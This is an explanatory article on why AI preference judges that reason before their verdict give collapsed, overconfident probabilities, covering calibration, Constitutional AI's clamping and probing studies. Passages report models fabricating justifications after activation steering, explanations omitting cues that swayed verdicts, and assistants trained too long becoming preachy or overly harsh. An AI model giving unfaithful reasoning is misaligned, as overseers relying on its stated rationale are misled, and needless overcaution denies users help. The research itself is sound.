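# Chain-of-thought reasoning before the verdict in AI preference labeling

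## How does a language model label preferences, and where does the reasoning go?

In AI preference labeling, a language model reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one, in place of a human annotator. Developers then train another model on many thousands of these picks. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid annotators make the comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used a model to decide which of two responses was less harmful, and called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. AI labels are appealing partly because they are cheaper. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated about $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one, at 2023 prices.

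The model that compares the responses is the judge (some papers say "feedback model" or "AI labeler"), and the token or phrase that identifies the better response is its verdict. A judge can give its verdict at once or first write out its reasoning, called the rationale. Judges that write a rationale first often agree better with people, but the probability behind the verdict then tends to collapse towards 0 or 1, so the label no longer shows how close the comparison was. Why this matters depends on where the probability comes from and how training uses it.

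### From one comparison to a label

In some of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a language model compares two summaries of a Reddit post. Its prompt contains instructions, the post, both summaries and a closing line, "Preferred Summary=". The model doesn't need to write an answer, because it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The researchers read off the log-probabilities of "1" and "2" at that position. Bai and colleagues used a similar prompt, with options (A) and (B), a written principle for choosing between them, and the ending "The answer is:".

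Suppose the judge assigns "2" a log-probability of -0.4 and "1" a log-probability of -1.2. Exponentiating turns these into probabilities of 0.670 and 0.301. They add up to 0.971 because the remaining 3% or so is spread over all other tokens. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.69 for Summary 2 and 0.31 for Summary 1. These normalized figures are the verdict probabilities, and the operation is a softmax over two options. The result depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, here 0.8, so values of -2.4 and -3.2 would also give 0.69 for Summary 2.

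The order in which a judge sees the summaries affects its choice. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order, the largest version of their judge, Google's PaLM 2, chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest version did so in 56%. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. A summary that scores 0.69 in one order and 0.59 in the other gets a label of 0.64. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) still averages over both orders before computing how uncertain a judge is.

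The researcher can then store either a soft label, which keeps the probabilities of 0.69 for one summary and 0.31 for the other, or a hard label, which rounds them to 1 and 0. Lee and colleagues kept the soft labels because they considered them more informative.

### Why keep the probability

The extra information is useful because many comparisons have no clear winner. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that human annotators agreed with one another on 73–77% of the summary comparisons in the dataset they used. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 people judged each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended user questions from the *Infinity-Chat* collection. They often disagreed, and on some pairs their answers were split almost evenly among the available options. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes pairs so ambiguous or dependent on context that even trained annotators struggled to name a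 winner with confidence.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Judging with Confidence* that the target to estimate is a distribution. They define the true preference for a pair as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer response B. Annotators may split 50/50 on a contentious pair and 80/20 on a clear but not unanimous one. A hard label records only a winner in both cases.

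The share of annotators who chose each response can serve as a soft label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds labels this way from four public datasets that have several annotations per comparison. Precise shares require many annotators. Three can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and even with ten, the standard error on a true share of 0.69 is about 0.15. A judge's verdict probability is a possible substitute that takes only two short queries and falls on a continuous scale, but it may not mean the same thing as an annotator share. A verdict probability of 0.69 may reflect how people would split, uncertainty about what they would say, or nothing meaningful.

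### What training does with the label

The labels go to a reward model, called a preference model in *Constitutional AI*. It reads a prompt with a single response and returns a score. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, spell out that the two responses in a pair receive their scores independently; the comparison enters only through the loss. Write Δ for the score of the first response minus the score of the second, and σ for the sigmoid function, σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(-Δ)), which turns any gap into a probability. If p is the label's probability for the first response, the cross-entropy loss is

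L(Δ) = -[p ln σ(Δ) + (1 - p) ln(1 - σ(Δ))]

With a hard label of p = 1 the second term vanishes, which leaves -ln σ(Δ), the standard loss for human preference data.

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is σ(Δ) - p. Training therefore widens the gap as long as the reward model's own probability is below the label, and narrows it when that probability is above. The slope is zero where σ(Δ) = p, which rearranges to

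Δ = ln(p / (1 - p))

For p = 0.69 the gap is 0.80. This is exactly the difference between the judge's two log-probabilities, because normalizing and then fitting carries the judge's log-odds directly into the reward model's scores. The target gap is 0 for a label of 0.5, 0.41 for 0.6, 2.20 for 0.9, and 4.60 for 0.99.

With a hard label (p = 1), no finite gap between the scores minimizes the loss, because the slope stays negative and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. In practice the scores stay finite because the reward model has to fit thousands of comparisons with one set of weights, and training stops after a few passes (two or three in Lee and colleagues' case). For the same reasons, the model will rarely match the exact gap for any single soft label. But hard labels still push the scores apart, and the push is the same for a narrow preference as for an obvious one.

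Reinforcement learning comes last. The model under training, known as the policy, writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lee and colleagues maximize the average of

(1 - β) × score - β × KL

where KL measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point and β, set to 0.05, is the price of drifting. The sizes of the scores matter here as well as their order, since a large score difference can pay for a large drift. An error of confidence in the labels can thus travel through the reward model into the behavior of the finished system.

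### How to tell whether the number is any good

Researchers usually test a judge by its accuracy against human labels. They round each soft label to its favored option and count how often that option matches the human choice. A judge that matches on 780 of 1,000 comparisons has an accuracy of 78%. Rounding discards how strongly the judge favored that option, which is the issue here. Verdicts of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same, so accuracy can't show whether the soft labels have collapsed.

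Accuracy doesn't measure calibration, which is how well a judge's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a judge is calibrated, people should prefer about 80% of the responses to which it gives a probability of 0.8. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared judges fine-tuned for the task with the models they were tuned from, and found similar calibration despite different accuracy.

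Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. One sorts the judgments into bins by stated probability, finds the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by each bin's share of the judgments. If a judge gives half its verdicts a probability of 0.9 and 70% of them are right, and gives the other half 0.6 and 60% of them are right, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. Real gaps can be much wider. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tabulates 490 pairs, and in the top bin, where the judge's token probabilities for response A averaged 0.98, A won only 61% of the time. The unweighted mean error over its five bins was 0.27.

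ECE has two weaknesses. It depends on the bin width, as Radharapu and colleagues note, and it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are informative. A judge that always answers 0.5 is useless, but its ECE is zero on a set where each position wins half the time.

The Brier score avoids both problems. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over comparisons. A label of 0.69 costs 0.096 if people prefer that response and 0.476 if they do not. Suppose now that people prefer a response with true frequency q and the judge says p. The expected cost works out to

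(p - q)² + q(1 - q)

The second term is the disagreement among people, which no judge can remove. The first is smallest when p = q, so a judge does best by stating the true frequency. Statisticians call scores with this property strictly proper. For a 70/30 comparison, an answer of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, while an answer of 1 gives 0.30, even though it favors the right winner. The cross-entropy loss above, or log loss, is also strictly proper. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses both as its main measures for groups of pairwise judges because neither needs bins.

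### Where the rationale goes

So far the judge has answered without reasoning first. Lee and colleagues add a rationale in two steps. They first replace the closing line of the prompt with a request to consider the coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality of each summary and explain which is better, followed by "Rationale:". The judge then writes an explanation of up to 512 tokens (61 on average), always choosing the most probable next token. In the second step, the researchers add the rationale and the usual "Preferred Summary=" to the end of the original prompt and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. The rest of the pipeline does not change, but the verdict probabilities now also depend on the rationale.

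For the post about the girlfriend, that text began with the claim that Summary 2 was better. It then included a criticism of Summary 1 for stating that she had graduated from college, which Summary 1 does not state. The prompt for the second step, which asked for a preference, therefore already contained an answer and a partly wrong argument for it. Bai and colleagues also found that the reasoning tended to name the winner, so they limited the resulting probabilities to a range of 0.4 to 0.6, a correction called clamping.

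Prompting alone can produce a short explanation of this kind, without any training to write it well, but developers can also train the reasoning itself. Li and colleagues had their judge write an optional chain of thought and then, instead of a verdict token, the probability that response B is better. Reinforcement learning rewarded the whole text with 1 - (p - y)², where p is that probability and y is 1 if the annotator preferred B and 0 otherwise. The annotator was another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas. The reward is one minus the Brier score, so on average it is highest when the judge states the true frequency with which annotators prefer B, even though each training example had only one vote. Training for correct verdicts alone would not encourage this, because a judge could receive the full reward without ever expressing doubt.

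Commercial reasoning models are a harder case because they think before answering and their providers hide the thinking. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* explains that users of its Claude models receive a summary of the reasoning or nothing, never the original text. Users cannot switch thinking off on several current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, although the model may skip it on a simple request. OpenAI also offers optional summaries and withholds the raw reasoning tokens, according to its page *Reasoning models*. Users therefore cannot append the original reasoning to a prompt and query the model again, as the two-step procedure requires.

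The verdict's token probabilities may also be unavailable. In mid-2025, Microsoft listed log-probabilities as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models on its platform. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning effort set to "none", but similar requests to GPT-5.2 failed for some of them. Without log-probabilities, a single query yields only a hard label, unless the judge's answer also includes a probability.

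## Why does reasoning first push the verdict's probability towards 0 or 1?

A judge that reasons first has usually named the winner before it reaches the verdict, and it predicts the verdict token from that text. After "Summary 2 is better because it covers the main point", the token "2" is very likely, even if the two summaries were close in quality. The verdict probability therefore mostly measures how clearly the rationale favors one summary.

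*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) calls this effect sharpening. A judge starts with probability spread across the possible verdicts, and loses that spread when it commits to one of the many lines of reasoning it could have written. The uncertainty moves from the verdict to which line of reasoning the judge happens to write.

### One rationale out of many

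Suppose a judge samples its words according to their probabilities, so that it can write many different rationales for the same prompt x. Let P(r|x) be the probability that it writes rationale r, and P(A|x,r) its verdict probability for response A after that rationale. The averaged probability weights each rationale by how likely the judge is to write it:

P(A|x) = Σ P(r|x) P(A|x,r), summed over all rationales r

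Say that 70% of the rationales favor A and end with a verdict probability of 0.98 for A. The other 30% favor B and end with 0.02 for A. The averaged probability is

0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.692

A judge that writes one rationale reports either 0.98 or 0.02, never the average over possible rationales, 0.692. A reader can't tell from either number that other rationales would have led to the opposite verdict.

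Over many attempts, the rationales leave the average probability of A at 0.692, because the 70% that raise it by 0.288 cancel out the 30% that lower it by 0.672. Anyone who looks only at the judge's confidence in its own choice will still see an increase on every attempt, since the probability of the winning response rises from 0.692 to 0.98 when A wins and from 0.308 to 0.98 when B wins.

A judge that always takes the most probable next token, as Lee and colleagues' did, would write the same rationale for a given prompt each time, so repeated runs would not reveal that 70% of sampled rationales favor A and 30% favor B. That rationale could even favor B. If nearly all the rationales for B share one opening while those for A begin in many different ways, the most probable first words may lead to B. The judge would then give A a probability of 0.02, even though most of its sampled rationales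 favor A.

### How much uncertainty a single rationale hides

Count a verdict for A as 1 and a verdict for B as 0. The variance of such an outcome is p(1 - p), which for the averaged probability is 0.692 × 0.308 = 0.213. The law of total variance splits this into the variance that remains after a particular rationale and the variance between rationales:

- within a rationale: 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.020
- between rationales: 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.98 - 0.02)² = 0.194

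About 91% of the uncertainty thus comes from which rationale the judge writes, and the verdict token's probability can reflect only the remaining 9%. The split depends on how decisive the rationales are. If they led to verdict probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 instead, the choice of rationale would account for 32% of the uncertainty, and a single verdict probability would reflect much more of the total.

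Now suppose that people really do prefer A 70% of the time. The expected scores for different reports are as follows, with lower values better:

| Probability reported for A | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.692 (averaged) | 0.61 | 0.210 |
| 0.5 (no information) | 0.69 | 0.250 |
| 0.98 (rationale for A) | 1.19 | 0.288 |
| 0.02 (rationale for B) | 2.74 | 0.672 |
| 0.98 or 0.02, from one sampled rationale | 1.65 | 0.404 |

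A judge that reports 0.98 for A picks the response that most people prefer, but it scores worse than one that always reports 0.5. Its log loss is especially high because people prefer B in 30% of cases, and the judge gave B a probability of only 0.02. The last row averages over both kinds of rationale. Its Brier score is 0.194 higher than that of the averaged probability, which is exactly the variance between rationales. Sampling one rationale and reporting its verdict probability adds that variance to the error.

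### Hiding the answer from the model

If naming the winner raises the verdict's probability, deleting the name should lower it. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, ran this test on models that answer questions about images. They had Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, reason about questions from a general-knowledge benchmark, and kept the 3,900 cases in which its final answer also appeared in its reasoning. They then masked every occurrence of that answer in the reasoning and recomputed the final answer's probability.

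Their measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if a confidence score ranks the right answers above the wrong ones as well as possible and 0 if it ranks them no better than chance. The answer's probability scored 0.498 when the model did not reason and 0.141 when it did. Masking the answer in the reasoning brought the ratio back to 0.475. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210, so the gain did not come merely from damaging the text. The small remaining gap suggests that reasoning can imply its conclusion without stating it.

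Welch and colleagues also ruled out length as the cause, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence. They found that during the reasoning, the answer's probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), a study of language models on written exam questions, however, found a larger rise for wrong answers than for right ones.

These experiments support the mechanism but did not test it on preference labels. They used questions about images, which have correct answers, whereas a close preference may have none. The masking test also gave less clear results on a benchmark of visual mathematics, where removing random tokens substantially worsened the ranking, presumably because it disrupted the calculation.

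### Looking for doubt in the verdict token

A judge might still give the losing option a noticeable probability at the verdict position. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, looked for this in fact-checking judges, which read a claim with evidence and decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. The judges chose "supports" or "refutes" for many claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, and Xu checked whether "conflicting" had been almost as probable as the verdict they gave.

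The first attempt asked for a single letter as the answer, so that the most probable alternatives would be the letters for the other three verdicts. Instead, they were punctuation marks and fragments of further text. Those three letters had log-probabilities between -24 and -30, which are probabilities of less than one in ten billion. Sometimes the answer letter was not the first token.

Xu then returned to the ordinary prompt, which asks for a reasoning field followed by a verdict field, and looked at the token that begins the verdict word. The alternatives there were the other verdicts, but they had almost no probability. Across 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the judge had taken a side on conflicting evidence, "conflicting" never appeared among the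 twenty most probable tokens. Xu's explanation is that the judge has already settled on a verdict in its written reasoning, and the verdict token only repeats it.

In another of Xu's measurements, the same model ran on two different servers with the same prompt, always taking the most probable token. The verdicts differed on 62 of the 279 claims, or 22%. The cause is unknown, and the servers may not have run the model in quite the same way. But there was no sign of this instability in the verdicts' probabilities, which were all at least 0.99998.

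Nor does a missing runner-up mean that the judge cannot recognize the other side. Xu asked four judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two of them, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, passed the checks Xu had set for this question. They said yes on 29 of 44 and 28 of 45 of the conflicting claims on which they had taken a side. (gpt-oss-120b failed the checks, so the question stays open for the model in the token experiment.)

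A model can also state its uncertainty in words after reasoning. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models. In 33 of 36 settings, their stated confidence was better calibrated than that of comparable models without extended reasoning. Reasoning therefore doesn't have to destroy a model's information about its uncertainty, but the probability of the verdict token after reasoning is a poor measure of it.

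### Does the rationale decide the verdict or justify it?

The 70/30 example assumes that the judge could have chosen either response until it wrote its rationale. Another explanation is that the judge had already chosen, and the rationale only justifies the choice. The collapse is consistent with both explanations, because a rationale that supports A makes "A" the likely next token in either case.

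The accounts predict different results when the judge is rerun on the same pair. If the rationale determines the verdict, the rationales for a close pair will favor A on some runs and B on others. If the judge has already chosen before it writes, nearly all its rationales will favor the same response, so the averaged probability will also be close to 0.98 and sampling more rationales won't reveal any uncertainty. In that case, a researcher should also be able to read the verdict from the model's internal activations before the rationale begins, and deleting the rationale should rarely change the verdict.

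*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested both implications on five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on spotting anachronisms and on judging whether behavior is socially acceptable. It ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

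When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. The researchers also pushed the models' activations in the direction the probe had found, which often flipped the answer. Some models then invented facts to fit the new answer, such as the claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. These inventions look like justification after the fact, but the push continued while the model was reasoning, so it may have steered the reasoning as well as any earlier choice.

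However, in another intervention, they inserted reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer. Every model then changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, the questions on which the models needed reasoning least. A model can thus have an answer before it reasons and still follow reasoning that contradicts it.

High probe scores also depend on how settled the model's answers are. The activations before the rationale are the same on every attempt, so no probe can predict which words the model will happen to sample. If every question in a set split 70/30, half of them towards "yes" and half towards "no", even a perfect probe would reach an AUC of only 0.70. Cox and colleagues sampled the model's answers, so scores near 1 imply that it had a settled answer to most of their questions, but not that it would have one for a close comparison.

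Other experiments find the same dependence on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared probes and forced early answers with a monitor that read only the written reasoning. On easier questions, the models had their final answer long before it showed in the text, but on harder ones the answer emerged during the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a model would call a tool by reading its activations before it started reasoning. Changing those activations flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new decision in its reasoning.

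*Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite for models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 from the conversation text alone. With thinking turned off, the AUC at the same position was 0.997. With thinking on, the probe could read the decision only near the end of the reasoning.

A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may instead detect the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined puzzles in which a model mentions a wrong candidate before it names its answer. Just before that mention, their probe identified the wrong candidate 97% of the time and the eventual answer 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. With a different model, task and probe, they found the final answer easier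 to decode than the next candidate mentioned, so their warning does not invalidate every probing result.

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) draw a related distinction between decoding a judge's preference from its activations, changing its verdict by editing them, and showing that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict. They did the first two and do not claim the third. They edited the activations of 41 judges, and the edits began to flip verdicts a little over halfway through the network's layers. These judges did not reason before giving a verdict, so the result concerns how a direct verdict forms and does not show what role a rationale plays.

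Studies of irrelevant cues show at least that a judge's explanation can be incomplete. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to responses, such as "new" and "old". Swapping the labels changed verdicts, but the judges' justifications did not mention them. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed only the labels on pairs of summaries and found that both the rankings and the explanations moved towards the labels. A cue could have this effect by fixing the choice in advance or by making certain rationales more likely, so the results of both experiments fit either account.

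Tapwal and colleagues found that verdicts and explanations became more stable when judges had to write down and lock their evidence before scoring the summaries. Xu similarly had judges list the evidence on each side before the verdict. Three of the four judges then took a side on conflicting evidence less often, by 8 to 11 percentage points, so what a judge writes first can change what it chooses. For GPT-5.6 Terra, part of the drop came from being more likely to call any evidence conflicting. Yet in 18 of the 27 cases where Terra still took a side, its own list included evidence for the other side.

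These results suggest that a judge often leans towards one response before it writes anything, and that the rationale influences the verdict most when the lean is weak or the task needs working out. This is compatible with the 70/30 example, because a lean can make one kind of rationale more likely without determining which one appears. The number of preference pairs that could go either way can be measured directly by sampling several rationales for each pair and counting how often each response wins.

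### Three different probabilities

It is easy to treat the averaged probability as the number the judge would have given without reasoning. In fact there are three quantities:

- The direct probability is what the judge gives when it answers at once.
- The single-rationale probability is what it gives after one particular rationale, 0.98 or 0.02 in the example.
- The averaged probability is the mean of the single-rationale probabilities over everything the judge might have written, here 0.692.

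The law of total probability relates the averaged probability to the single-rationale ones, but it doesn't constrain the direct probability, which comes from a different prompt. The model may respond differently when asked to answer immediately than when asked to explain first. Suppose one summary reads well but contains an invented fact. A judge might give it 0.60 when answering immediately but an averaged probability of 0.20 when reasoning first, because most of the rationales identify the error. In that case, reasoning has changed which summary the judge prefers, so the direct probability can't be used in place of the averaged one.

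In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) study models that solve mathematics problems. They compare stopping a model at any point in its reasoning and forcing an answer with letting it finish. They prove that the expected difference in accuracy equals the sum of the changes that the remaining reasoning is expected to make to the forced answer's probability of being correct. The same proof works if one replaces "the answer is correct" with "the judge chooses A". A judge's probability of choosing A without reasoning therefore equals its average probability after reasoning only if the expected changes over the whole rationale add up to zero, and nothing guarantees that they do.

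An answer forced partway through reasoning can be a poor predictor of the final answer. At 90 points where a small reasoning model held a correct answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a false hint that another answer was right. When they forced an answer immediately, the model was correct in only 32% of cases. When they let it continue, it finished correctly in 94%, almost the same as without the hint. The gap was much smaller when no hint was inserted. At 379 points where the same model held a correct answer, continuing lowered its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average.

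Some evidence suggests that, for judgments without a clear answer, reasoning moves a model further in the direction it already leaned. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) had models reason about forecasts, contested opinions and whether to accept academic papers. Another model read each step and scored the belief it expressed between 0 and 1. In a rational reasoner, the current belief should not predict the direction of the next change. *Martingale Score* regressed the change on the current belief and found a positive slope in 51 of 54 setups with chain-of-thought reasoning. For paper reviews, the average slope was 0.086 per step, so a belief 0.2 higher at the start of a step tends to gain an extra 0.017 during it.

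A second model inferred these beliefs from text, so they are not token probabilities. But if judges of preference pairs behave the same way, their probabilities averaged over rationales will tend to be more extreme than those they give without reasoning, even before accounting for how each single rationale pushes the probability towards 0 or 1.

None of the three probabilities has to match what people prefer. The averaged probability came close in the example because the judge's rationales happened to split almost exactly as people did. If 95% of the rationales had favored A, the average would have been 0.93, and people might still have split 70/30.

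## What did constitutional AI find, and why did it clamp the probabilities?

Bai and colleagues encountered the collapse at Anthropic in 2022 while training an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They hoped that reasoning would make the judge more accurate and leave a readable record of why it preferred one response. Accuracy improved, but the verdict probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on them learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers then clamped the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the assistant behaved better.

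### How the experiment worked

Training had two stages. In the supervised stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticized and rewrote its own answers. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, this fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each such prompt, and a judge picked the less harmful one. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a language model wrote the other 140,335, for a total of 182,831 comparisons.

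The researchers added 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful response, and trained one reward model on the combined data. AI had labeled 57% of the comparisons, including all of those for harmlessness.

Each AI comparison used one of 16 principles, drawn at random. Most are instructions to choose the less harmful or more ethical response, worded slightly differently, and a few add a warning against sounding preachy or accusatory. Drawing from all 16 produced a noticeably more robust reward model than repeating a single principle.

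The judge that answered immediately was a pretrained model, trained only to predict text, and its prompt began with some solved examples. For the reasoning version, the researchers switched to the helpful assistant, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because it usually wrote better rationales. They also rewrote the prompt as a dialogue in which the judge's turn begins with "Let's think step-by-step".

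The prompt for the reasoning version contains six examples with handwritten rationales, all of which end by choosing one response. One rationale describes two outlines for an essay on the fall of the Roman Empire as roughly comparable in quality, then ends with (B) because of its formatting. Another describes both responses as bad but ends with (A) because it at least mentions that the conduct is illegal. A judge that imitates these examples will commit to one side even on a near tie, so the prompt itself may have contributed to the collapse of the probabilities toward 0 or 1.

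### Did reasoning make the judge more accurate?

Bai and colleagues tested possible judges on 438 comparisons with known answers. They took 221 from an earlier set that had become too easy, since models were choosing the better response well over 90% of the time. The other 217 were new and harder. Most concerned subtle harms, and in some the correct choice was a harmless and helpful response over an evasive one.

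Larger models were significantly more accurate when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Averaging the probabilities from five sampled rationales added a small further gain. The trend suggested that judges with more than 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, would be competitive with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

With 438 questions, an accuracy of around 80% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Testing every method on the same questions makes comparisons between them less noisy, but a small gain could still be partly luck.

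Reasoning also helped in a separate test on 254 conversations, in which the model judged whether an assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically. The researchers kept only conversations that a crowdworker and an independent reviewer had both put at the same end of the harmfulness scale. A verdict close to 0 or 1 does little damage in such clear cases. In the training comparisons, however, both responses came from the same model answering the same prompt, and many pairs may have been about equally harmless. Neither test shows how accurate the judge was on those pairs.

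### From soft labels to clamped ones

Without reasoning, soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated. With reasoning, the soft labels were close to 0 or 1, so they were almost the same as hard labels.

Constitutional AI mentions sampling several rationales per comparison as the way to get real soft labels, and its accuracy test had already averaged five. Doing the same for the training data would have meant generating 914,155 rationales instead of 182,831. The paper does not report trying this, and clamps the probabilities instead. Clamping them to 20–80% improved the results slightly and 40–60% improved them further, so the main results use 40–60%.

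The Constitutional AI paper does not define the "more extreme responses" that came from unclamped labels, but its description of assistants trained for too long suggests what clamping was meant to prevent. These assistants responded too harshly to harmful requests, or reassured almost everyone with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The paper then discusses clamping as a remedy, along with drawing from all 16 principles and rewriting some of them to discourage overreaction.

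Crowdworkers compared the assistants by talking to two at once and choosing between their responses at every turn. They made 10,274 choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness across 24 versions saved during training. The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, on which a 70-point lead means winning about 60% of the time. The assistant trained on reasoned, clamped labels seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on direct soft labels. If the choices were spread evenly, each version had about 860 helpfulness comparisons and 680 harmlessness comparisons, so a difference of 10 or 20 points could be due to chance.

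Both assistants were significantly more harmless than those trained only on human labels. But the comparison somewhat favored them, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were harmless, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasiveness. Another measure avoided this problem. The researchers trained a model to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4, and applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 provocative prompts. The predicted harm fell during training for both assistants, as it did for the one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

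### What clamping does to the reward

Bai and colleagues explain why the probabilities needed correcting but not why such a narrow range worked best. The loss function suggests an answer, because a more confident label asks for a larger score gap. Kundu and colleagues give a conversion for Anthropic's reward models in which one unit of score equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points:

| Label for the preferred response | Target score gap | Gap in Elo points | Pull on equal scores |
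|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 798 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 241 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 70 | 0.10 |

The last column is the size of the loss's slope when the two scores are still equal, which is p - 0.5. A label of 0.6 therefore starts with about a fifth of the slope of a label of 0.99, and its slope reaches zero at a much smaller gap between the scores.

Clamping limits confidence but cannot recover how close a comparison was. If an obvious choice and a near tie both end with a verdict probability of 0.98, both get a label of 0.6, which shows only which response the judge chose.

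The reward model can still learn a little about how close two responses are when it sees many similar pairs. Suppose the judge's rationales favor a polite refusal over a blunt one in 70% of such pairs and the blunt one in the rest. Hard labels then average 0.70 for the polite refusal, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. Clamped labels average 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, which corresponds to a gap of 0.16. If the judge favors the polite refusal in 99% of pairs, the gaps are 4.60 and 0.40. With either kind of label, the reward model can learn that the 99% preference is stronger, but this information comes from disagreement among the judge's verdicts and would be there without the clamp. Clamping also compresses the gaps unevenly, dividing the smaller one by about 5 and the larger one by about 12.

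Smaller gaps weaken the reward relative to the penalty for drift in reinforcement learning. Dividing every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying that penalty by ten. An extra 4.60 points for sounding maximally harmless may outweigh the penalty for a large change in behavior, but an extra 0.41 may not. Bai and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning settings from their earlier work in all runs, so they don't seem to have adjusted the penalty to offset the smaller gaps.

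Clamping also reduced the influence of the harmlessness data relative to the helpfulness data. Only the AI labels for harmlessness were clamped; the human labels for helpfulness were binary. When the reward model scored two responses equally, each helpfulness label pushed the scores apart with a strength of 0.5, and each harmlessness label with a strength of 0.1. Without clamping, the strengths would have been almost equal. With clamped labels, an assistant would gain less reward by becoming preachy to seem slightly more harmless, and any loss of helpfulness would count more against it. This could explain the milder responses even if clamping did not make the labels more accurate as probabilities.

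One could test this explanation by leaving the labels unclamped and shrinking the harmlessness scores another way, such as by giving those comparisons less weight in the loss. If that worked as well as clamping, the benefit would come from the scale of the reward. Bai and colleagues do not report this experiment.

### Clamping compared with label smoothing

Clamping resembles label smoothing, a standard way to keep classifiers from becoming overconfident. With two options, smoothing mixes each label p with an even split:

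smoothed label = (1 - ε)p + ε/2

Label smoothing with ε = 0.4 turns labels of 1 and 0 into 0.8 and 0.2, and ε = 0.8 turns them into 0.6 and 0.4. If every label is 0 or 1, clamping to 40–60% is identical to smoothing with ε = 0.8. This is very heavy smoothing, since a common value for image classifiers is 0.1.

The two methods treat less extreme labels differently:

| Judge's probability | Clamped to 40–60% | Smoothed with ε = 0.8 |
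|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Clamping leaves probabilities near 0.5 unchanged but erases the difference between 0.65 and 0.95, while smoothing keeps all labels in order but moves them closer together. The choice matters for a judge that answers immediately and gives many intermediate probabilities. It hardly matters when the judge writes a rationale first, because almost every probability is then near 0 or 1.

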